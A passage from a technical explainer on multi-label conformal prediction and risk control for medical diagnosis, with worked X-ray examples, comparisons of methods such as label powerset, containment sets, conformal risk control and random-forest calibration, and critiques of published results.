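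The opposite response is to add every unseen combination to every prediction set. This protects coverage but makes the sets very large. Tyagi and Guo also used a data set of yeast genes with 14 labels. By their count, only 16 of the 16,384 possible combinations occur in it, so each prediction set would contain at least the 16,368 unseen ones.

Much smaller sets can still be hard to use. A doctor can read three combinations and see that all of them include effusion, but would need a summary of fifty. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Source Detection on a Network* (2025), which is about finding the points where something began to spread through a network, describes collections of possible subsets as often impractical or uninformative.

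### Listing the combinations

The threshold defines the prediction set, but a computer still has to find the label combinations that belong to it. It can quickly score all 16,384 combinations of 14 labels. With 90 labels there are more than 10²⁷, far too many to check one at a time. Skipping some would break the guarantee, because the true label set could be among them.

A program can often rule out many combinations at once. In the X-ray example, any combination without effusion scores at least 0.92 + 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.03 = 1.60, even with the better-fitting value for every other finding. This exceeds the threshold of 1.20, so the program can rule out all eight such combinations in one step. Any combination with a pneumothorax scores at least 0.08 + 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.97 = 1.70, which rules out four more and leaves four to score individually.

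Najjar and colleagues extend this idea to scores with penalties for pairs of labels. Their search starts with no labels and adds them in order of decreasing probability. At each step, it calculates a lower bound on the score of every combination further down the branch by adding the contribution of the choices already made, the lowest possible contribution of the remaining choices, and the penalties so far. Because adding labels can create penalties but never remove them, the program can safely drop the whole branch if this bound is above the threshold. An earlier algorithm handled 90 labels, but only for scores without such penalties.

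In *Efficient Confidence Set Enumeration for Multi-label Conformal Classification*, Ledaguenel, Capelli and Lagniez (2026) study when a search of this kind is efficient. The delay between one combination and the next is a better measure of efficiency than total running time, because the prediction set may contain exponentially many combinations, and no program can list them all quickly. Their approach, known as the flashlight method, fixes one label at a time and enters a branch only after checking that it contains at least one acceptable combination. The search therefore skips empty branches and is efficient whenever the check is efficient.

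For a modular score, which is a sum of separate terms for each label, the check is as easy as the additions above, and the delay grows only in proportion to the number of labels. Penalties for pairs of labels make the check harder, because the best choice for one label depends on the others. The paper also considers problems where a Boolean circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" operations, specifies which combinations are valid. It proves that listing remains efficient if the circuit has certain standard properties, and uses this result to handle interactions between labels.

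Rules about valid combinations of labels are common in medicine. For example, a patient with a "large effusion" must also have an "effusion". *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) shows that deleting invalid combinations from a finished prediction set doesn't reduce coverage, because the true label set is always valid. This assumes that the recorded labels follow the rules too. If a clerk enters "large effusion" without "effusion", the method will always miss that recorded label set.

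A prediction set that can be listed quickly may still be long. The 2024 paper uses one minus the probability of the whole combination as its score, so the set contains every combination whose probability is above some threshold t. There can be at most 1/t of these because the probabilities add up to 1. With t = 0.10, the set has at most ten members, whether there are 16 candidates or 16,384. But with many labels, even the true combination can have a very low probability. Suppose a classifier treats 14 findings as independent and gives the right answer a probability of 90% for 12 of them and 10% for the other two. The true combination then has a probability of 0.9¹² × 0.1², or 0.28%. A threshold low enough to include it raises the limit to about 350 combinations.

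### Testing groups of combinations

Tyagi and Guo arrange the label combinations in a tree and test whole groups before single combinations. They measure the distance between two combinations by the number of labels on which they differ, then repeatedly merge the closest groups until only one is left. In their three-label example, the top layer has two groups of four combinations, the next has four pairs, and the last has the eight single combinations. Four labels would give layers of 2, 4, 8 and 16 groups.

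In each layer, a classifier predicts which group a case belongs to, and the method calculates a conformal p-value for each group. If a group's p-value is below the layer's error level, the method rejects the group and everything beneath it. The prediction set consists of the individual label combinations that the method has not rejected after the last layer.

Each layer has exactly one group that contains the true label set, so with four layers the method can lose the truth only by rejecting one of four particular groups. If the error level is 0.0125 in each layer, the union bound limits the total risk to 5%. This is the same division of the error level as in binary relevance. (The p-value formula printed in the paper counts the calibration scores *below* the new one, which would reject the groups that fit best. The coverage proof works in either direction, but only the reverse count gives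 useful sets.)

A second version is much less conservative. It uses held-out labelled cases to tune the per-layer error level so that the whole procedure just reaches the target coverage. In all three of Tyagi and Guo's data sets, the chosen level was well above α divided by the number of labels. A likely reason is that the same cases fail in several layers, since a case that fits its large group badly will often fit the smaller ones badly too.

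Ordinary label powerset tests the true combination only once, at the full error level, so the tree offers no advantage in coverage. The tree mainly improves how unseen combinations are handled. One variant gives each unseen combination the p-value of the group above it in the tree. If no training patient had both pneumonia and a pneumothorax, that pair could enter the prediction set only if similar combinations fit the new patient. This is more sensible than always including or always excluding the pair.

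However, the variant needs the full tree. Najjar and colleagues dispute Tyagi and Guo's claim that the method is efficient for large numbers of labels, because the tree has more than 2ᶜ nodes for c labels. They are right about this variant. To merge the closest groups, it must first compute the distance between every pair of label combinations, which is 134 million pairs for 14 labels and about 550 billion for 20. A smaller tree, built only from combinations in the data, is much faster but can never predict a combination that isn't in the data.

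### A list that contains every true finding

The containment approach produces a single list of findings instead of a set of combinations, and guarantees that the list includes all the true findings with probability at least 1 − α.

Each calibration patient's score is the highest score among their true findings. Suppose a patient has effusion and pneumonia, to which the classifier gave probabilities of 0.80 and 0.30. The individual scores are 0.20 and 0.70, so the patient's score is 0.70. The developer sets the threshold from the patients' scores as usual, and a new patient's list includes every finding whose score is at or below it. In the X-ray example the threshold is 0.75, so the list includes every finding with a probability of at least 0.25.

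The proof adds one step to the single-label proof. A list contains all the true findings exactly when it contains the worst-fitting true finding, which happens when the patient's score is at most the threshold. The rank argument gives the probability that the score meets this condition. Because each patient has only one score, there is no need to divide the error level among the findings, and 95% coverage again requires at least 19 calibration patients, regardless of the number of findings.

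Containment counts only omissions as errors, so a program that lists all four findings for every patient satisfies the guarantee but gives the doctor no information. Listing every label also satisfies the guarantee in single-label prediction, but there a long list clearly indicates uncertainty, because only one label can be true. In multi-label prediction, the length of the list depends on both how many findings the patient has and how uncertain the predictions are. A list of three findings could describe a patient who clearly has all three, or one who clearly has effusion and might have the other two.

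Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2022) warn in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* that on difficult tasks, meeting a coverage guarantee can fill the output with wrong candidates. Their main example is drug discovery, where every false candidate leads to an unnecessary laboratory experiment. They limit the number of false labels instead, an approach that the next section covers.

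Coverage across all patients can overstate coverage for patients with findings. A healthy patient has no findings to omit, so even an empty list counts as correct. If 60% of patients are healthy, an overall miss rate of 5% means a miss rate of 12.5% among the other 40%. Calibrating only on patients with at least one finding restores 95% coverage for that group. Patients with several findings may still have lower coverage than those with one, because omitting any one finding counts as a miss.

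### Findings surely present and possibly present

Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2021), in *Knowing what You Know*, use two lists. The inner set contains the labels that are surely present, and the outer set adds those that are possibly present. The guarantee is

P(inner set ⊆ true label set ⊆ outer set) ≥ 1 − α.

"Surely" is imprecise because, at 95% confidence, up to one patient in twenty can have an error in either list.

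A simple version needs a small change to the containment score. Each calibration patient's score becomes either the score of the worst-fitting true finding, as before, or the highest probability the classifier gave to any finding the patient does not have, whichever is larger. If the patient with effusion and pneumonia had a normal heart, but the classifier gave an enlarged heart a probability of 0.78, the score would rise from 0.70 to 0.78.

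Suppose the threshold is 0.80. The outer set contains every finding with a probability of at least 0.20, and the inner set contains those above 0.80. For the patient in the example, effusion is in both sets, while an enlarged heart and pneumonia are only in the outer one. The output is wrong only if a true finding has a probability below 0.20 or an absent finding has one above 0.80. In either case the patient's score is above 0.80, which by the rank argument happens at most 5% of the time. Cauchois and colleagues use a more refined method, in which thresholds can vary from patient to patient so that difficult cases get wider sets.

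This pair of lists seems the most useful of the four outputs for a doctor. It stays short with 14 findings, even when hundreds of combinations are possible, and the difference between the lists shows how much is uncertain, however ill the patient is. Healthy patients no longer count as correct automatically, because a false "sure" finding is an error. An empty inner set with every finding in the outer set is still a trivial solution, but a doctor would see at once that it decides nothing. Binary relevance can produce the same two lists by putting findings marked "present" in both sets and those marked "present or absent" in the outer set only, but it then has to divide the error level among the findings, which the single score avoids.

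The inner and outer sets lose information about which findings occur together. They allow every combination between them, which in the example is four, whereas label powerset narrowed the possibilities to three. The loss is greatest when findings tend to exclude each other. Suppose a patient has exactly one of the four findings, but the program can't tell which. Label powerset can express this with four combinations, but the inner set must be empty and the outer set must contain all four findings. Together they allow all 16 combinations, including none of the findings and all four.

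Cauchois and colleagues consider two remedies. The first is to output several pairs of lists, such as one pair that assumes pneumonia and another that assumes its absence. This recovers some of the lost information but gives the doctor more to read. The second is a score that uses a tree to account for interactions between labels. The nodes of this tree are individual labels, not the groups of combinations that Tyagi and Guo use. The tree structure makes the prediction sets quick to compute.

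*Conformal Prediction for Multi-Source Detection on a Network* raises two objections to such trees. First, the number of optimisation problems to solve when learning a tree grows with the square of the number of labels. This is manageable for 14 findings, which form 91 pairs, but 5,000 diagnosis codes form about 12.5 million. Second, even in small problems, a tree can't contain loops, so it can't directly link three conditions that all affect one another, such as heart failure, an enlarged heart and effusion.

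## Limiting the share of missed or false labels

Under containment, a list that omits one of a patient's six findings counts as a complete failure, just like a list that omits all six. A program that detects each finding 95% of the time, with independent misses, detects all six in only 74% of such patients. Raising that figure with the same classifier requires longer lists, which contain more false findings.

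A doctor who can use a nearly complete list may prefer to limit the share of true findings it omits, averaged over patients. In this example the limit is 5%. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) compared this goal with containment on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object. With an error level of 10% for both, containment gave larger sets because its criterion is stricter.

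### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control bounds the average of a chosen loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a family of nested sets. Here, C(λ) lists every finding with a probability of at least 1 − λ, so raising λ lowers the cut-off and can only add findings. The loss must never rise as the set grows, and it must have a known maximum B. The share of missed findings meets both conditions, with B = 1:

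L(λ) = 1 − (number of true findings in C(λ)) / (number of true findings).

A patient with no findings has nothing to miss, so the loss can be set to zero. The developer then chooses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If the patients are exchangeable, the new patient's expected loss is at most α. The extra B allows for the new patient having the largest possible loss.

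With 99 calibration patients and α = 0.1, the calibration losses plus 1 may total at most 10, so the losses may total at most 9, an average of 9/99, or about 0.0909, per patient. The table shows the classifier's probability for each true finding in four invented patients, and the total loss for the other 95.

| Patient's true findings | Missed at cut-off 0.50 | At 0.41 | At 0.40 | At 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
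| 1. Effusion 0.90, enlarged heart 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Effusion 0.80, pneumonia 0.30 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3. Effusion 0.95, enlarged heart 0.75, pneumonia 0.40 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Pneumothorax 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other 95 patients, total | 10.67 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 4.50 |
| All 99 patients, total | 12.50 | 9.33 | 9.00 | 5.50 |

A cut-off of 0.41 has an average loss of only 9.4%, but it fails because (9.33 + 1)/100 is more than 10%. At 0.40, the third patient's pneumonia enters the list and the total loss drops to 9, so the developer uses this cut-off. The list for the X-ray patient from the previous section then includes effusion (0.92) and an enlarged heart (0.70), but not pneumonia (0.35).

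Containment at the same error level would need a cut-off below 0.40, because it allows at most nine of the 99 patients to have any omitted labels. At 0.40, the losses total 9. Each patient contributes at most one point and patient 2 contributes only half a point, so at least ten patients have omissions.

The proof compares the chosen setting, λ̂, with λ*, the smallest λ at which the average loss of all n + 1 patients, including the new one, is at most α. Nobody can calculate λ* in practice. The new patient's loss can't exceed B, so any λ that satisfies the developer's rule also keeps this average within α. Therefore λ̂ is at least as large as λ*, and the new patient's loss is no greater at λ̂ than at λ*. λ* depends only on which n + 1 patients are in the group, not on their order. Under exchangeability, the new patient is equally likely to be any member of the group, so the expected loss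 at λ* equals the group's average, which is at most α.

If every patient has exactly one finding, each loss is 0 or 1 and the rule becomes ordinary split conformal prediction. Both methods need the same minimum number of patients, because B/(n + 1) alone must not exceed α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on MS COCO with 4,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on the share of labels missed. That share averaged 9.96% over 1,000 random splits of the data. They also tested the method on outlining polyps in the gut, where the loss was the share of polyp pixels missed. With 1,000 calibration images, this loss averaged 9.87%.

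With few calibration cases, the rule can make the lists longer than the guarantee requires. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, calculate how much of the permitted loss the rule leaves unused and use that remainder to shorten the lists without weakening the guarantee. They tested this on small photographs from 100 classes, with 50 calibration cases and a 15% limit on loss. The average loss rose from 14.21% to 14.95%, and the average list shrank from 10.77 labels to 8.92.

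### Unequal losses behind the same average

An average missed share of 10% could mean that every patient has ten findings and loses one, or that one patient in ten loses every finding and the rest lose none. For a patient with a single finding, the missed share is either 0% or 100%. It is 100% for patient 4, whose pneumothorax is missing at every cut-off in the table. If no patient has more than three findings, anyone with an omission has a missed share of at least a third, so up to 30% of patients could have one.

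Healthy patients also lower the average share of missed labels if their share counts as zero. Calibrating only on patients with findings again avoids this. Some papers use the opposite convention. Fisch and colleagues score the share of labels found as zero when there is nothing to find. In their test on names in news sentences, about 20% of the sentences contained no names, so even a perfect program would have scored only about 80%.

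One remedy is to limit how many patients have a large loss. The developer replaces each patient's loss with 1 if it exceeds a threshold such as one half, and with 0 otherwise, then applies the same rule. With that threshold and α = 0.05, at most 5% of patients have more than half of their findings missed, on average over calibration sets. This bounds a quantile of the loss, and *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) also studies such bounds for missed labels. Containment is the strictest case, in which any loss above zero counts as large.

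None of these versions distinguishes a serious finding from a trivial one. As with joint coverage, a program can miss every pneumothorax and stay within the limit. If 1% of patients have one, missing them all adds at most one percentage point to the average missed share.

### Weighted losses and separate limits

The loss can give more weight to serious omissions. In an example by Bates and colleagues, where each brain scan has one diagnosis, the loss is 100 for missing a stroke and 0.1 for missing a normal scan. In multi-label problems, weighting the share of missed findings doesn't fully work, because missing a patient's only finding gives a loss of 100% whatever its weight. The developer has to add up the weights of the missed findings instead.

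Suppose a missed pneumothorax adds 10 to a patient's loss, any other missed finding adds 1, and the average loss may be at most 0.1. The program may then miss a pneumothorax in up to 1% of all patients. If only 1% have one, it may miss them all. To limit misses to one in twenty of those patients, a missed pneumothorax must add 200 to the loss. With four findings, the maximum loss B is then 203, so B/(n + 1) is within the limit only if n, the number of calibration patients, is at least 2,029. About 20 of them would have a pneumothorax.

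The weights can also determine which findings enter the list first. Bates and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are correct, ranking each finding by its probability times the weight given to missing it produces the shortest lists on average. For the X-ray patient, a pneumothorax with a probability of 3% and a weight of 200 would rank above effusion at 92%. This may suit an emergency department, but pneumothorax would appear on a great many lists.

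The other remedy is to set a separate limit for each finding. The simplest version in *Conformal Risk Control* calculates the cut-off each finding needs and applies the most cautious one to all of them. If pneumothorax needs a cut-off of 0.02, the X-ray patient's list contains all four findings. Using each finding's own cut-off avoids this. To limit the miss rate among patients who have a finding, the developer must calibrate on those patients alone. This is the class-conditional method again, so a 5% limit requires at least 19 patients with each finding.

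*Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) applies the same idea to groups of images in segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class. It describes calibrating separately in each group but recommends limiting the average risk over the groups, which has the same weakness as macro-coverage.

### A guarantee for one calibration set

The guarantee of conformal risk control, like marginal coverage, holds on average over calibration sets as well as patients. In the MS COCO test, the missed share averaged 9.96% across the splits, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, so nearly half of the splits probably exceeded the 10% limit. Part of this variation came from the test images, but a hospital that calibrates once still has a substantial chance of being somewhat above its limit.

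Risk-controlling prediction sets address this. They offer the same kind of guarantee as Vovk's bound for a single calibration set, but for other losses too:

P(average loss on future patients ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. The user chooses δ, often 10%. Bates and colleagues calculate an upper confidence bound on the true average loss at each setting and choose the smallest λ from which the bound stays below α. The simplest bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, requires the average calibration loss to be below α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the two methods allow the following average losses on the calibration set:

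| Calibration patients | Conformal risk control | Risk-controlling sets, simple bound |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 9.1% | none |
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 6.6% |
| 4,000 | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 8.9% |

With 99 patients, the correction is 10.8 percentage points, which is more than the limit itself, so the program has to list every finding. Sharper bounds need a smaller correction, and Bates and colleagues recommend one that adapts to how much the loss varies. As a rule of thumb, they suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for a 10% limit and 10,000 for a 0.1% limit. The cases must also be independent draws from one population.

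This guarantee is more relevant for a hospital with enough data, but it applies to a calibration set of fixed size. A hospital that recalibrates each month as it collects data from more patients has repeated chances to get a bad threshold. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) develops a version that covers the whole sequence of thresholds. In both versions, the risk is an average over patients.

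### Limiting the number of false findings

Limiting missed labels does not limit false ones. Fisch and colleagues instead limit the false labels and find as many true ones as they can within that limit. They can require either that the average number of false labels be at most k, or that the probability of more than k false labels be at most δ.

The method ranks the labels by probability and adds them one at a time, which produces a sequence of nested sets. A neural network estimates how many false labels each set contains, and calibration sets a threshold for this estimate. The program then outputs the largest set whose estimate is within the threshold. The earlier proof applies in the opposite direction, because adding labels never reduces the number of false ones. The maximum loss is now the length of the longest permitted list. With 14 findings, 99 calibration patients and k = 1, the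 calibration lists may contain at most 100 − 14 = 86 false findings in total, or 0.87 per patient.

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on drug screening, where each task had 100 candidate molecules and typically about 15 correct ones. When limited to an average of at most five false candidates, the method found 36.1% of the correct molecules, while a list of fixed length tuned for the same limit found 29.8%. Prediction sets built for 90% containment found 97.2% but included 63.6 false candidates on average. With that many false candidates allowed, the method found 97.0%. The method therefore lets the user trade missed labels against false ones, but how good the trade-off is still depends on the classifier. In diagnosis, limiting only false findings would be risky, because a program that lists no findings would meet the limit.

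### Limiting the false discovery rate

The false discovery rate is the average share of listed findings that are false, with an empty list counted as zero. It can rise and fall as a list grows. Suppose the X-ray patient has effusion and pneumonia. Listing effusion alone gives a false share of 0. Adding an enlarged heart raises it to 1/2, adding pneumonia lowers it to 1/3, and adding a pneumothorax raises it to 1/2 again.

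This breaks the proof of conformal risk control, which needs the loss at λ̂ to be no higher than at λ*. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the loss can rise as λ increases, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the user sets. Replacing the loss at each λ with the largest loss at that λ or any higher value restores the guarantee, but this works well only if the original loss was already nearly non-increasing.

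*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of cut-off as a series of hypothesis tests. For each cut-off, the null hypothesis is that the false discovery rate exceeds α, and the program certifies the cut-off as safe if the p-value is small. In *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022), the program starts with very short lists and lengthens them until a test fails. Testing many cut-offs usually requires a stricter standard for each, but a fixed order makes this unnecessary because the program can certify an unsafe cut-off only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ.

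With the simple Hoeffding correction, 4,000 calibration cases, a 20% limit and δ = 0.1, a cut-off passes if the average false share on the calibration set is below 18.3%. *Learn then Test* can also require a cut-off to meet several limits at once, for example 20% for false discoveries and 10% for missed findings. If no cut-off passes, the method returns none, which is better than guaranteeing limits that the classifier can't meet.

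Newer work instead bounds the expected loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the excess over α depends on stability, meaning how much the loss changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration set. For general bounded losses, the excess shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The failure can be mild. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) reports a simulated multi-label test in which the ordinary method exceeded a 15% limit in about 10.5% of 400 repetitions, while one of the corrected versions never did.

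Fisch and colleagues object that the false discovery rate is a poor target when true labels are few. If a patient's only true finding ranks tenth, any list that includes it is at least 90% false, so a stricter limit on each list would force an empty one. The objection is slightly overstated because the limit applies to an average across patients, and accurate lists can offset a bad one. But a program could also meet the limit by giving short, safe lists to easy patients and nothing to difficult ones. For a doctor checking 14 possible findings, "at most one false finding per patient on average" is also easier to understand than a percentage of a list whose length varies.

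## Random forests as the source of the score

A limit on missed findings, like ordinary coverage, holds whichever classifier supplies the scores. Many medical studies use a random forest, which handles missing values well, as it does records that mix symptoms, measurements and test results. Each tree is trained without about a third of the training cases, so a developer can calibrate on those cases instead of setting aside a separate calibration set. This saves data but weakens the guarantee, and there may be no guarantee if the forest scores training patients and new patients differently.

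### Scores from votes and leaves

*conformalClassification* (2018), which describes a package for the statistical language R, treats the share of trees voting for a label as the natural measure of how well the label fits. Subtracting this share from one gives the nonconformity score used in the earlier examples, so a diagnosis with 430 votes from 1,000 trees scores 0.57.

The vote margin compares a label with its strongest rival. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* uses this version:

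score = 0.5 − (share for the label − highest share for any other label) / 2.

Suppose that the probabilities for patients A, B and C in the first section were vote shares. Their leading diagnoses, and the runners-up for B and C, then have these scores:

| Patient | Diagnosis | Vote share | One minus share | Margin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Appendicitis | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| B | Cholecystitis | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.465 |
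| B | Dyspepsia | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.535 |
| C | Appendicitis | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.485 |
| C | Cholecystitis | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.515 |

Patient C's best diagnosis fits worse than patient B's second-best by vote share, but better by margin, because no other diagnosis got more votes for patient C. A leading diagnosis never has a margin score above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 or more prevents empty sets. The two scores are identical when there are only two possible answers, so the choice between them makes no difference in binary relevance, where each finding is either present or absent.

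Yang, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Using random forest for reliable classification and cost-sensitive learning for medical diagnosis*, use the leaves instead of the votes. Their score starts from the proximity of two cases, which is the share of trees in which both end in the same leaf. For a case i with label y, they calculate

raw(i) = n_y / Σ prox(i, j)²,

where n_y is the number of cases with label y and the sum runs over the other cases j with that label. They then subtract the median raw value for the label and divide by the typical deviation from that median:

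score(i) = (raw(i) − median_y) / σ_y.

Suppose a new patient has proximities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to four patients with dyspepsia. The squares add up to 0.46, so the raw value for dyspepsia is 4/0.46, or 8.7. If the proximities to four patients with cholecystitis are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the raw value is 4/0.06, or 66.7. With a median of 6 and a deviation of 4 for both diseases, the final scores are 0.7 and 15.2, so dyspepsia fits much better. Squaring gives most of the weight to close matches, so one patient with a proximity of 0.8 counts as much as sixteen with a proximity of 0.2.

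This measure ignores how closely the new patient resembles people with other diseases. Devetyarov and Nouretdinov (2010), in *Prediction with Confidence Based on a Random Forest Classifier*, tested a variant, suggested by Wang and Yang, that takes this into account. The variant divides the sum of the k highest proximities to patients with other labels by the sum of the k highest proximities to patients with the proposed label. With k = 1, dyspepsia scores 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and cholecystitis 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Both measures assume that each patient belongs to one class, which is a problem when patients have several diagnoses (see the section on chronic fatigue).

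Devetyarov and Nouretdinov compared a vote-based score with the proximity ratio on ten data sets. They measured how often each method gave more than one label at 90% confidence, so lower figures are better. On blood samples from an ovarian cancer trial, the figure was 16.0% for the vote score and 13.8% to 16.0% for the ratio, depending on k. It was 31% to 80% for conformal predictors based on nearest neighbours or support vector machines. On the breast cancer samples, every method gave multiple labels for 78% to 83% of cases, while on the abdominal pain data most methods almost never did. The choice between votes and proximities usually made little difference, although the vote score was clearly better on one set of protein data (11.1% against 17.0% and 18.3%).

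### Calibrating a forest

Full conformal prediction is especially slow with forests. With n old cases and L possible labels, the direct version grows (n + 1) × L forests for each new patient, which is 3,003 forests for 1,000 old cases and three diagnoses. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Jaggi (2021), in *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning*, timed a two-class problem with 46,415 training cases. A single prediction took 82 hours with the direct version and 43 hours with their optimised version.

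Devetyarov and Nouretdinov use a much faster method. They add the new patient to the training data with a trial label and grow one forest on all the cases. Each case, old or new, is then scored using only the trees that were trained without it (its out-of-bag trees). This takes one forest per label for each new patient. *coverforest* (Meehinkong and Ponnoprat, 2025) states that the coverage guarantee for this method holds only with infinite data. That seems too pessimistic, because the forest treats the new case exactly like the old ones, so the rank argument applies with any number of cases.

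With a held-out calibration set, the developer trains only one forest and keeps the full guarantee, but must split the data between training and calibration. If an archive has 90 patients with a rare disease and the developer holds out half the records, the trees can learn from only about 45 of them, leaving the rest to set the threshold.

Out-of-bag calibration needs only one forest and uses every case to grow it. Each tree is grown on a random sample of n cases, drawn with replacement from the n training cases. The chance that this sample misses a particular case is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 36.8% when n is large. In a forest of 1,000 trees, about 368 can therefore score each training case as if it were new, and the developer sets the threshold from these scores. But a new patient gets votes from all 1,000 trees, whereas each training case gets votes from a different subset. Marques F., Artes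 and Graziadei (2024), in *Projected random forests and conformal prediction of circular data*, point out that the scores are then no longer exchangeable, which removes the exact guarantee.

A weaker coverage guarantee holds for a stable forest, one whose scores would change little if it contained every possible sample and also included the new case. Coverage is then at least 1 − α minus a term that depends on the size and probability of those changes. A hospital cannot tell from the bound how large this term is for its own data, but in practice it may be small. On simulated data with a 90% target, coverage was between 89.9% and 90.8%, and on hourly wind directions in Brazil it was 89.5%. The forest's intervals were also shorter than those of two rival models with held-out calibration, but because the models differed too, this doesn't show how much of the gain came from the calibration method.

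Another version restores a coverage guarantee without assuming stability. For each training case, the trees trained without it score both that case and the new patient with the proposed label. The method rejects the label if the new patient scores worse in nearly all of these comparisons. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) adapted this approach from the method in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019), which refits the model once for each training case, leaving that case out. The earlier paper proves coverage of at least 1 − 2α for its method and shows that the ordinary jackknife, which lacks the paired comparison, has no assumption-free guarantee.

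The forest version requires the number of trees to be random, because every tree leaves out the new patient but only some leave out any given training case. To remove this difference, the method starts from a hypothetical larger forest that could have included the new patient. It draws at random how many of those trees would have left the patient out, and grows only that many.

| Method | Forests needed | Cases used to grow trees | Guaranteed coverage at α = 0.1 |
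|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with a new forest for each score | (n + 1) × L per new patient | all | 90% |
| Full, with out-of-bag votes | L per new patient | all | 90% |
| Held-out calibration set | one | some | 90% |
| Plain out-of-bag calibration | one | all | none without a stability assumption |
| Jackknife+-after-bootstrap | one | all | 80% |

The 80% is a worst case. Meehinkong and Ponnoprat tested three methods on four data sets, one of which covered 1,700 heart attack patients: the paired out-of-bag method, a related method that grows ten forests, and held-out calibration. Over 50 repetitions, median coverage was generally close to the target, and well above it on handwritten digits. Set sizes varied much more between repetitions with held-out calibration than with the other two methods. A hospital with thousands of records has little reason to give up the stronger guarantee of held-out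 calibration, but one with a few hundred may prefer the steadier set sizes.

### The tests by Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues combined their outlier measure with smoothed p-values, which should give coverage exactly equal to the confidence level. They grew 1,000 trees and tested the method by tenfold cross-validation on eight benchmark data sets. The table gives the percentage of prediction sets that contained the true label. Bold figures are more than three standard errors below the target, even after allowing for rounding.

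| Data set | Cases | Classes | At 95% | At 90% | At 85% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders | 345 | 2 | 94 | **80** | **78** | **66** |
| Pima (diabetes) | 768 | 2 | 96 | 87 | 81 | 82 |
| Sonar | 208 | 2 | 96 | 93 | 82 | 76 |
| House votes | 435 | 2 | 98 | 90 | 84 | 80 |
| Satellite images | 6,435 | 6 | **92** | 90 | 84 | 81 |
| Isolet (spoken letters) | 300 | 26 | 94 | 88 | 85 | 79 |
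| Soybean diseases | 683 | 19 | 96 | 92 | 88 | 79 |
| Covertype (vegetation) | 500 | 3 | 96 | **82** | **78** | 76 |

The paper describes the method as well calibrated, with negligible fluctuations. Most of the table fits this description, but the results for liver, covertype and satellite images don't. At 80% confidence, the liver data should produce about 69 misses in 345 cases, but the reported 66% coverage means about 117. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 345), or 2.2 percentage points, so the 14-point shortfall is 6.5 standard errors. For covertype at 90% confidence, the reported 82% coverage means 90 misses instead of the expected 50, an excess of 6.0 standard errors. The shortfall for satellite images at 95% confidence is smaller in percentage points, but with 6,435 cases it amounts to about 190 extra misses, or 11 standard errors.

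The errors are somewhat dependent because the cross-validation training sets overlap. Even if the standard error were twice as large, the liver result at 80% would be more than three standard errors from the target.

Yang and colleagues also compared how often their random forest method and two others gave exactly one label. On the liver data at 90% confidence, the forest gave a single label for 80% of cases, compared with 36% for nearest neighbours and 58% for a support vector machine. The forest's lead may not reflect greater efficiency, because its sets contained the true label only 80% of the time, and missing the true label twice as often as intended makes it easier to give smaller sets. On the house votes data, where coverage was on target at 90% confidence, the forest led nearest neighbours by only 2.3 percentage points and the support vector machine by 3.8.

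The leukaemia test used the activity of 12,558 genes to sort children's leukaemias into six subtypes and a group of others, with 215 training and 112 test cases. When forced to choose one label, the forest made two mistakes, both in the rarest subtype, which had six test cases. Yang and colleagues stress that they used all the genes, while the support vector machine in their comparison needed a separate step to select genes. The support vector machine classified every case of the rarest subtype correctly, but the forest matched or beat it on the other five subtypes.

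| Confidence | 99% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets containing the true label | 97.64% | 93.24% | 88.05% | 83.90% | 77.65% |
| Sets with exactly one label | 100% | 98.41% | 98.32% | 87.64% | 82.94% |

All five coverage figures are within sampling error of their targets, but they conflict with the figures below them. At 99% confidence, every set has one label. Lowering the confidence can only remove labels, so each set must either stay the same or become empty. At 90%, only 1.68% of the sets are empty, so coverage should still be at least 95.96%, but the reported figure is 88.05%. The two rows therefore can't come from the same predictions, though they may come from separate runs.

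The class-conditional results are better. The thyroid data contain 7,200 patients, of whom 6,666 are normal and 166 belong to the rarest class. According to the paper, ordinary conformal prediction was poorly calibrated in that class at most confidence levels. With class-conditional p-values, coverage in the three classes was 90.4%, 91.1% and 90.1% at 90% confidence, and 80.8%, 81.0% and 80.5% at 80% confidence. The rarest class had 73 test patients, so chance alone could easily move its coverage by five points.

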